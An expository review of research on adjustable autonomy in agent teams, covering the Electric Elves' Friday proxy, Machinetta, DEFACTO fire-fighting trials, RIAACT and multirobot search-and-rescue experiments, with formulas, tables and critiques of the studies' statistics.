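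Earlier research on adjustable autonomy mostly assumed a single choice between giving a decision to the user (H) and leaving it with the agent (A). For example, Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut acted, did nothing or opened a dialogue, depending on how likely the user was to want its help. A single choice is reasonable when the user is at the computer and nobody else is waiting.

### Calculating what a strategy is worth

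To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues use the quality of each decider's decision, the probability of a reply at each moment, the cost of leaving the decision unmade, and the price and length of any delay. Quality combines how likely a decider is to be wrong with how much harm the mistake would do. The expected utilities of the three simplest strategies are:

```
EU(A)   =  Q_A(0) − W(0)

EU(H)   =  ∫₀^∞ P(t) · [ Q_H(t) − W(t) ] dt

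EU(HA)  =  ∫₀^T P(t) · [ Q_H(t) − W(t) ] dt
           + [ Q_A(T) − W(T) ] · ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt
```

Q_H(t) and Q_A(t) are the expected quality of a decision made at time t by the human and the agent, respectively. P(t) is the probability density of the human's reply time, W(t) is the waiting cost accumulated by t, and T is the time when the agent takes back control. The first part of the last formula covers replies that arrive before T, and the second covers the case where no reply has come by then.

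A delay sets the clock back. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, waiting becomes as cheap as it was 15 minutes earlier. For a delay of length v and price c at time s, the total cost by a later time t is:

```
W(s)  +  [ W(t − v) − W(s − v) ]  +  c
```

In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 6. The user's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. Waiting carries no penalty for the first 10 minutes, then a penalty of 2 per minute.

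If Friday acts immediately, the team gets 6. If Friday asks, the probability that no reply comes within 10 minutes is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Asking, then taking control back if no reply has come after 10 minutes, has an expected value of 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 6, or about 8.5. Waiting indefinitely is much worse. In the 37 per cent of cases without an early reply, the expected further wait is another 10 minutes, which lowers the value by 20, so the overall expected value is 10 − 0.37 × 20, or about 2.6.

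Friday could also use a delay to get 10 more free minutes, but only if no reply has come by minute 10. Acting at that point has a value of 6. Delaying returns Friday to the original situation, which has a value of about 8.5, minus the value lost through the delay itself. Delaying is therefore better than acting if that loss is below about 2.5.

The table adds a second case, in which Friday's own decision is worth −20 because it might cancel a meeting with the director. A delay subtracts 1 from the value in both cases.

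| Strategy | Friday's decision worth 6 | Friday's decision worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | −20.0 |
| H | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| H(5)A | 7.6 | −8.2 |
| H(10)A | 8.5 | −1.0 |
| H(10)DH | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| H(10)DH(10)A | 9.1 | 5.6 |

The five-minute timer does fairly well in the first case and very badly in the second, which matches what happened in the office. When Friday's judgement is poor, the best strategy in the table is to ask, delay, and then leave the decision with the user.

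### When to take control back, and when to delay

Scerri and colleagues show that, in general, an agent should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. In the example, the expected cost of further waiting at minute 10 is 20. The difference in quality is 4 in the first case and 30 in the second, so Friday should take back control only in the first.

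With an exponential distribution, the expected further wait is still 10 minutes however long the user has been silent. If the harm from waiting rises steadily, the comparison is therefore the same at minute 10 as at minute 60, and an agent that shouldn't take over as soon as waiting becomes harmful never should. Scerri and colleagues draw the same conclusion and consider this distribution a reasonable approximation for users who move around. The approximation seems doubtful for long silences, because a user who hasn't replied for an hour may well not have seen the question. In that case the expected further wait gets longer, which strengthens the case for taking control back.

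A delay is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from waiting for the user's reply by more than the harm it causes. It helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user who is very unlikely to reply won't use the extra time, and one who replies quickly hardly needs it.

The example also shows how a sensible calculation could lead to 50 delays. If the first delay runs out without a reply, Friday faces the same choice it faced at minute 10, and with a penalty of 1, another delay again looks worthwhile, as does the one after that. A penalty that rises with each delay prevents this, since people mind a third postponement more than the first. Scerri and colleagues prove that no fixed number of delays is best in general by showing that any number is optimal in some situation.

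They also tested whether longer strategies matter outside the office by generating random problems with 3 to 25 deciders. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases and usually had fewer than eight actions. When the penalty for waiting rose very slowly, it was generally best to give control to the best decider and leave it there. When the penalty rose quickly, the best strategy usually gave that decider a brief chance to decide and then took control back. The best strategies varied most when the penalty rose at rates between these extremes. But every problem included an agent that could answer instantly with the lowest-quality decision, and the penalty always rose exponentially. Both conditions favour strategies that ask first and then take control back, so the 70 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often real teams need more than one transfer.

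### From strategies to a policy

A sequence chosen in advance can become unsuitable when the user leaves the office, because how quickly people answer depends partly on the device they are using. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and about an hour on a hand-held computer. They took about two days to say whether they wanted to give a presentation.

Friday handled this with a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A standard algorithm, value iteration, then works out the best action in every state:

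```
V(s)  =  max over a of  [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]
```

V(s) is the value of being in state s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in that state, and s′ is a state that may follow. The algorithm starts with rough values and recalculates them repeatedly. The result is a *policy*, which specifies an action for each state. A policy works like a collection of strategies, because when the user's location changes, Friday can take the action specified for the new state.

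For a meeting, the state included who had control, whether the user had replied, how close the meeting was, whether it had already been rescheduled, and where the user was. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because the designers divided time very finely. Friday could ask its user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that its user would or wouldn't attend. Waiting is useful well before a meeting because users can better judge whether they will be late as the time approaches.

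The reward has five parts:

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| User's answer | A reward for getting a decision from the user |
| Changes to the schedule | A penalty that takes into account the number of attendees, the length of the delay and the time left; effectively infinite from the fourth delay onward |
| Other people's time | A penalty for keeping attendees waiting, based on how late the user is likely to be |
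| The meeting itself | A reward if it takes place, and a larger one if the user attends |
| Interrupting the user | A penalty that depends on the channel, with a phone message costing more than a dialogue box |

Chalupsky and colleagues describe one resulting policy. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user still isn't there at the scheduled time, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. This strategy, HD, gives the user another chance to answer or turn up.

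The model assumes that any answer is correct, for example that a user who asks for a 15-minute delay will arrive 15 minutes late. If the user doesn't answer, Friday uses their location to estimate when they will arrive.

### Letting users forbid and require actions

Users often know things about themselves that the designers don't, but few could express them as rewards and probabilities. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users restrict the policy directly, by forbidding or requiring particular states and actions. Some users forbade Friday to reschedule meetings to lunchtime. Someone who always answers when in the office could require Friday to ask whenever they are there at the time of a meeting.

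Under the policy, a forbidden state must have zero probability of occurring, and a required state must have a probability of one. The algorithm ensures this by working backwards. If a user's constraints rule out every action in some state, the algorithm also forbids that state and any earlier action that might lead to it. Friday therefore can't end up in a state where it has no permitted action.

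When choosing between actions, the algorithm first avoids anything forbidden, then satisfies as many requirements as possible, and then considers expected reward. If a requirement conflicts with a prohibition, the algorithm follows the prohibition, and Friday can detect the conflict and notify the user. Scerri and colleagues prove that a policy obeys all the constraints whenever the algorithm reports that it does.

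The proof concerns the model, so the guarantee can fail when something happens that the designers didn't include. It also covers only one proxy, so a user's ban on lunchtime meetings doesn't stop a colleague's Friday proxy from moving a shared meeting to noon.

Scerri and colleagues applied all ten of the users' constraints together to the meeting model, which had 2,760 states in this test. The constraints eliminated 1,180 states and reduced the average number of actions in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. This roughly halved the number of digits in the count of possible strategies. It also cut the time to compute a policy by 28 per cent, and by 53 per cent in an enlarged model with 4,400 states. Friday still had to compute a policy, because even all ten constraints left many strategies open, and each user had supplied fewer than ten.

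### Seven months in the office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings and made many thousands of decisions about whether to ask, act or wait. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half their meetings were delayed, including regular meetings that didn't take place because of travel. Friday usually delayed at least half of these meetings on its own.

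The group sent very few emails about late arrivals during this period. Some users began coming a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because Friday published their location.

Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again after the new method replaced the decision trees. They explain that Friday now asks before it cancels an important meeting because the model assigns a large penalty to a wrong cancellation. When its judgement is poor, it can delay instead of guessing. It avoids strings of short delays because one longer delay has a higher expected value. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

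This is good evidence that the new method was safe enough for daily use, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. The designers had effectively banned a fourth delay, so the ban alone would have prevented another series of 50. They didn't run the two methods side by side, and they don't report how often users disagreed with actions Friday took alone. The main users also belonged to the research group that built the system, and presumably understood how it behaved better than most office workers would. The worst outcome was a badly handled meeting, so the deployment doesn't test the method where a wrong decision could injure someone.

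Scerri and colleagues also compared the strategies Friday followed with the values their formulas gave. They used only cases where the user stayed in one place, because the formulas don't account for movement.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Strategy Friday followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
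| Small, at the meeting room | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting room | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

(The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones.)

The match is close only if we ignore the initial delays, as Scerri and colleagues do. They explain that Friday delayed to reduce its uncertainty, which the simpler formulas leave out. But in four of the six cases Friday postponed the meeting twice before asking its user anything, and the other attendees would certainly have noticed. The enormous losses for H come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. Nobody should wait indefinitely for a late colleague, as the formulas imply, but we can learn little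 from these figures about how bad that would be.

The theory was more useful for the presenter auctions, where the decision was when to stop waiting for bids or for the team leader's choice. The software settled five of seven auctions, and a person settled the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Conditions varied little between auctions, and the theory predicts that one fixed strategy is enough in that case. The group therefore replaced the general decision code with three lines that implemented HA. On the records of three earlier auctions, the short version closed with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the time left, compared with 25, 14 and 29 per cent for the original. This is a small test, but it suggests that designers can use the formulas to find out when they don't need the more complicated method.

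### Why Friday asks most when delays have a middling cost

The designers had to choose weights for the parts of the reward, so they varied one weight at a time and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask, delay or make an announcement.

As the penalty for delaying a meeting rose, Friday delayed less and more often announced that its user wouldn't attend. The number of states in which it asked its user rose at first, then fell. When the penalty is very low, a mistaken delay does little harm, so Friday can postpone the meeting without asking. When it is very high, Friday can safely rule out postponing. The user's judgement is most useful in between, where either choice could be a significant mistake. Scerri and colleagues say that nobody had reported this pattern before.

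The cost of other people's time produced a similar rise and fall, for a partly different reason. Friday's own decisions are good enough when that cost is low, but when it is high, waiting for an answer is too risky, even though Friday may decide poorly. A very high cost also made a third delay worthwhile in some states, despite the heavy penalty for it.

A proxy's independence doesn't show how good its judgement is. It may act alone because little is at stake, or because waiting for a better decision-maker would harm the team. But the penalty for delay had only a modest effect, as Friday always asked in between 48 and 68 of the 2,800 states. These counts also weight every state equally, although some may occur daily and others almost never. They describe Friday's policy, and Scerri and colleagues didn't check whether its behaviour with real users followed the same pattern.

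Friday also asked less often as the expected reply time increased, with a fairly sudden drop at a point that depended on the cost of asking. When that cost was near zero, Friday sometimes asked even if a reply would probably take a long time.

The designers had only estimated the weights used in the office, but small changes to them made little difference to the policy. Elsewhere in the tested range, small changes could alter the policy sharply, especially changes in how much the meeting was worth without the user. A team that adopted the method for other work would have to repeat these tests with its own weights.

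### More than one decision at a time

The theory treats each decision in isolation. But a user with five unanswered questions is less likely to answer any of them promptly, so each new question makes the estimated reply times for the others too optimistic. Scerri and colleagues recognise this but leave it for later work because including it would make the calculation considerably harder.

Each Friday also planned without considering the others' plans. If one is about to delay a meeting, another doesn't need to interrupt its own user about being late. Scerri and colleagues suggest options their strategies don't include, such as handing over only part of a decision, or letting the proxy act and the user reverse the action afterwards. Reversal would suit a postponed meeting better than a cancelled one, since people may already have made other plans after a cancellation.

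Competition for people's attention was a minor problem in an office where each proxy had its own user. It is much more serious in the setting of *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004), where many drones share a few people.

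## Which coordination decisions Machinetta refers to people

Each Friday proxy had one user and a calendar listing most of the decisions it might have to raise. A few operators who share many aircraft have no such list. Each Machinetta proxy tracks a few plans and communicates with a handful of acquaintances, so no person or proxy on the team has a complete picture of what the team is doing. A map of the aircraft would help only a little, because an aircraft that has been circling without a task for ten minutes can look the same as one that is searching.

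*The Future of Disaster Response*, by Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, reports that Machinetta's proxies make the overwhelming majority of coordination decisions themselves and refer only key ones to people. If the operators can't see trouble developing, the team has to identify those decisions and bring them to the operators. In their 2004 paper on adjustable autonomy and coordination, Scerri and colleagues had the proxies do this by looking for three warning signs.

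### A vacant role, an idle member and a late plan

The signs are a role that nobody can fill, a member without a task, and a plan that runs past its expected time. Since Machinetta represents jobs like "find a driver" as explicit roles, a program can check how such a job is going and judge whether a person should look at it. If no person answers, the software makes the decision. The earthquake team can illustrate what a person might add in each case. (The options and defaults in these examples are illustrative.)

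Suppose the offer of a driver's role has passed from proxy to proxy and no one has taken it. The team could keep looking, accept a less skilled driver, or cancel the plan and release the crew waiting for the truck. A fire chief might know that another station is sending drivers in twenty minutes, or that the burning building is an empty warehouse. If the chief doesn't answer, the software could keep searching for a while and then cancel the plan, freeing the crew for other roles.

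Deciding what to do with an idle truck is less urgent. The truck may be a useful reserve, or it may be in a part of the city where the fires are already out. The chief could leave it there, send it to refuel, or move it to where the wind is likely to carry the fire next. The safe default is to leave it available, since its proxy can still accept a role that another proxy offers.

A plan running late is the most informative sign, because it can reveal problems that the plan's author didn't foresee. For example, the Machinetta plan for fighting a fire didn't mention the building collapsing, but a collapse could still make the plan exceed its time limit. The team can then continue the plan, cancel it, or start again with more crews. A person may be able to find out why the plan is late, for example by calling the crew, whereas the proxy may have a record only of the delay. If nobody replies,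 letting the plan continue is reasonable when the likely cause is a fire that is hard to put out, but not when the crew may be in danger.

A proxy can easily detect all three signs, since it needs only local information and a clock. Some failures produce none of these signs. If two members start separate plans for the same fire, both plans may have full crews and finish on time, while another fire burns unattended because no proxy has a report of it.

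### What happens to a late plan

Suppose a crew normally puts out a fire of a certain size in 30 minutes, but one is still burning after 45. A proxy involved in the plan detects the overrun and creates a small mobile program, similar to the ones that carry roles around the team. The program contains the reasoning about the problem and a transfer-of-control strategy like Friday's.

The program moves to the proxy of someone who could make the decision. Friday usually had one obvious person to ask, but Machinetta may have several. The fire chief might make the best decision but already have six questions waiting, while a deputy with less experience is free. The calculation from the Electric Elves, which weighs the likely quality of each person's answer against the likely wait, still applies. One possible strategy is to give the chief two minutes, then the deputy two minutes, and then let the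 software decide.

The crew keeps fighting the fire while the question is pending. A separate program carries the question, which isn't a step in the team plan, so no part of the plan has to wait for the reply. Scerri and colleagues therefore say that people can take responsibility for key coordination decisions "without risks to the coordination due to slow responses".

That is true of the risk that the team will stop and wait, as happened to the helicopter company and the first Fridays. But a slow reply has other risks. The chief may cancel the plan based on a ten-minute-old report, just as the crew is getting the fire under control. If the building has become unstable, continuing to work is the dangerous option, and the few minutes the program spends looking for a person increase the danger.

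### Many questions for a few people

Scerri and colleagues tried the method with many uncrewed aircraft and only a few people, so several programs may need a decision from the same person at once.

If each program's strategy covers only its own decision, an urgent question can time out and go to the software while the person deals with a trivial one. Ranking the questions by importance would help, but new ones keep arriving, and a person can't work well if the list changes every few seconds.

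Setting the warning signs to go off easily makes the problem worse. In an invented example, 50 plans are under way and five are in real trouble. A short time limit flags all five, along with 15 healthy plans. If the operator has time for four of these 20 questions and can't tell which are serious, on average only one will concern a plan in trouble. A longer limit misses one of the five but flags only four healthy plans, so on average two of the four questions the operator answers will concern plans in trouble.

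### Fire engines under human command

DEFACTO, a system for training fire commanders, provides evidence of how well people make decisions for a team of Machinetta proxies. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005), in *The DEFACTO System*, describe trials in which a person and a team of simulated fire engines try to save the buildings of a city. Each engine has a proxy. The coordination decision is which engines to send to which fires, and the trials compared four ways of making it:

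| Strategy | Who assigns engines to fires |
|---|---|
| A_T | The proxies, as a team |
| H | The person |
| AH | Each proxy acts individually and passes on any task its engine can't perform immediately |
| A_T H | The whole team of proxies tries first, and the person gets the tasks it fails to assign |

The last strategy resembles the first warning sign, because a fire goes to the person only when the team can't find an engine for it.

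Three volunteers each tried the three strategies that involve a person, with teams of four, six and ten fire engines. They completed three 15-minute runs of every combination, or 27 runs each. Including two hours of training, this took each person about nine hours. Every run began with the same fires, and the score was the number of buildings saved.

With four engines, the proxies saved about 50 buildings on their own, and the strategies that included a person saved more. For all three volunteers, A_T H, which has the team try first, also did better than H, which gives the person every decision.

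When the number of engines rose from four to six, Subjects 2 and 3 saved fewer buildings under AH and A_T H. The proxies on their own kept improving as the team grew. With ten engines, they outperformed every strategy that involved Subject 1 or Subject 3, including the one that left the person only the tasks the team couldn't assign.

According to Schurr and colleagues, the 2003 prototype paper had concluded that human involvement always benefits the team. Their results contradict this, but three volunteers are too few to show how often human involvement fails to help. Each volunteer also faced the same fires 27 times, so practice may have affected the comparison between strategies.

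### Why more engines made some commanders worse

One explanation is that people can't keep up with a larger team. The number of assignments each volunteer made gives some support to this:

| Strategy and team size | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, 4 engines | 91 | 138 | 117 |
| H, 6 engines | 92 | 129 | 132 |
| H, 10 engines | 154 | 180 | 152 |
| AH, 4 engines | 118 | 146 | 133 |
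| AH, 6 engines | 128 | 144 | 136 |
| AH, 10 engines | 132 | 72 | 97 |
| A_T H, 4 engines | 104 | 109 | 116 |
| A_T H, 6 engines | 83 | 120 | 58 |
| A_T H, 10 engines | 64 | 38 | 57 |

When the volunteers had to make every assignment themselves, they made only about 40 per cent more assignments on average with ten engines than with four.

Schurr and colleagues had built this limit into a mathematical model of the strategies. There are N engines and D tasks, and each engine completes one task per time step. The team loses one point per step for every unfinished task. Simplifying their notation, the values of the first two strategies are:

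```
A_T:   Σ (t = 1 to T)  [ N·q − (D − N·t) ]

H:     Σ (t = s to T)  [ n·h − (D − n·(t − s)) ]  −  D·(s − 1)
```

Here q is the quality of the proxies' decisions and h is the quality of the person's, with h assumed to be higher. The person starts late, at step s, and can use only n engines effectively. As the team grows, n rises towards a fixed limit, so the value of involving a person levels off. The value of leaving the proxies to work alone keeps rising and eventually exceeds it.

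This agrees with the results for Subjects 1 and 3 with ten engines, but it doesn't explain the drop at six, because in the model the quality of a person's decisions stays the same as the team grows. Schurr and colleagues found that, with six engines, the volunteers sent fewer engines to each fire under AH and A_T H. These were worse assignments, because several engines together put out a fire faster and more reliably than one. The model can't represent this mistake, since every engine in it completes its own task at each step.

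Schurr and colleagues reject the explanation that the volunteers simply gave fewer orders, because the totals for four and six engines are similar. That is true of most of the table, but Subject 3's total under A_T H fell from 116 to 58, so for that volunteer the number of orders may have mattered as well as their quality.

The volunteers also worked only from a flat map and a list of tasks. The researchers left DEFACTO's three-dimensional view out of these trials so that navigation skill wouldn't affect the scores. In a separate test, 20 people who knew the University of Southern California campus took an average of 17.1 seconds to find a building in a three-dimensional picture and 29.3 seconds on the map. When they saw the three-dimensional view of two burning buildings, 90 per cent changed how they had allocated the engines. This suggests that the map had left out information they considered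 important, though the test doesn't show that their new choices were better.

To choose a strategy, Schurr and colleagues suggest testing a person with about four engines and comparing the score with that of the proxies alone. A good score would justify involving that person in somewhat larger teams. But Subject 3 did better than the proxies with four engines and worse with ten, so a small trial can't establish how well a person's skill will carry over to larger teams.

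### When the proxies disagree with the person

Friday's model and the DEFACTO strategies treated a person's answer as final. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) responded to the fire-fighting results by letting the proxies question that answer. If the software predicts that a person's decision will substantially reduce the team's reward, the team can carry out the decision anyway or first try to resolve the disagreement.

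Resolving it takes an uncertain amount of time, and the fires may spread in the meantime. RIAACT therefore calculates a policy that depends on the exact time left. Unlike Friday's model, it treats time as continuous, so it doesn't need a separate state for each small time step. In one policy, a person who has control should make the decision if more than 3.6 seconds remain before the deadline. Once less time remains, control should go to the agents, whose decisions are faster but worse on average.

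The test used six fire engines and a simulated person, so that the researchers could run it enough times for statistical analysis. In each run, the person's decision conflicted with the agents' assessment, and the fires would become uncontrollable in 8.7 seconds. The researchers assumed a 50 per cent chance that the agents' objection was useful. RIAACT saved more buildings, on average over 50 runs, than either always accepting or always rejecting the person's decision.

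The benefit shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. It was smallest, though still statistically significant (p = 0.016), when resolution took 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2. At that speed, the team would resolve only about one disagreement in twenty before the deadline.

These results depend heavily on the assumed values. Oddly, the stated settings give a human decision a higher reward when it conflicts with the agents' decision (7.5 buildings) than when it agrees (6), although resolving conflicts is meant to increase the reward. The test also leaves out how a real commander would react to software that disputes an order when fires are about to spread. Some would reconsider, and others would probably stop listening to it.

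### Operators searching a damaged building

A later trial had more participants and a more realistic simulator, but a smaller team. In *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, Wang, Lewis and Scerri had 14 people search a damaged building for victims with three simulated robots. The building contained mirrors, transparent plastic and debris. Each robot and the operator's screen had its own Machinetta proxy.

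Every participant worked for 20 minutes in each of two conditions. Under manual control, the robots moved only when the operator drove them or set waypoints for them. In the mixed condition, the robots chose their own routes and the proxies kept them from searching the same places. The operator could also take over any robot, which afterward went back to searching by itself. Each building contained 14 victims.

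Wang and Lewis, in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, add a comparison with robots that had no operator, based on 16 runs in each of the two buildings:

| Comparison | Area explored | Victims found |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed and manual | More with mixed control (p < 0.004) | More with mixed control, but not clearly (p = 0.088) |
| Mixed and no operator | No significant difference (p = 0.58) | More with mixed control (p < 0.001) |
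| Manual and no operator | More with no operator (p < 0.001) | More with manual control (p < 0.001) |

The participants found a median of seven victims in one building and eight in the other, while the robots alone found five. The robots couldn't recognise victims, so the researchers counted a victim as found if it was on a robot's camera for at least two seconds and filled at least a ninth of the small picture. The size of the human advantage depends partly on that rule.

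The evidence that the proxies helped people find victims is weaker than the first report suggests. Wang and colleagues call the advantage over manual control significant (p = 0.044), but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The two-tailed test in the later report gives twice that value, 0.088, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The increase in the area explored is significant under either test.

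It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from coordination, because the mixed condition let the robots both plan their own routes and avoid each other's. Wang and colleagues therefore say they can't credit the results to coordination alone. Wang and Lewis later conclude that even this limited cooperation helped, but the earlier caution seems right, because the experiment had no condition in which robots planned their routes without cooperating.

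Operators who switched between robots more often tended to find more victims. In the mixed condition, the number of switches accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in victims found, compared with 37 per cent under manual control. Wang and Lewis suggest that frequent switching gives operators more chances to look at the places the robots are passing. Another possible explanation is that more skilled operators both switch more often and find more victims.

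Six of the 14 participants said they trusted the robots' autonomy and changed the robots' plans only when they had time to spare. They found more victims than the others. They also reported being better at using the controls, so the trial can't separate the effect of trust from that of skill.

Wang and Lewis think the DEFACTO volunteers did badly because the fire-fighting plans were too complex and interdependent for a person to follow. Searching a building is easier to divide, because the robots can handle the driving while the person looks for victims. In DEFACTO, the person and the proxies made the same kind of decision about the same fire engines, so a poor choice by one could spoil a good choice by the other. This comparison suggests giving people decisions that need an ability the software lacks, such as recognising victims, rather than whatever the software has failed to finish.

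In the search trial, however, the operators watched three robots and stepped in when they chose to, so it doesn't test Machinetta's warning signs, which are meant for teams too large to watch. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, give an idea of how large that is. In their earlier experiments, people who directed search robots by setting points on a route were at or beyond their limits with 12 robots.

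Lee and colleagues then gave pairs of operators 24 robots. Some pairs took 12 each, and others shared control of all 24, as in a call centre. The pairs that divided the robots searched larger areas but found no more victims than the pairs that shared them. If a program can send a question to any available person, sharing the work makes it more likely that somebody is free, but the question may reach someone who hasn't been following the part of the team it concerns.
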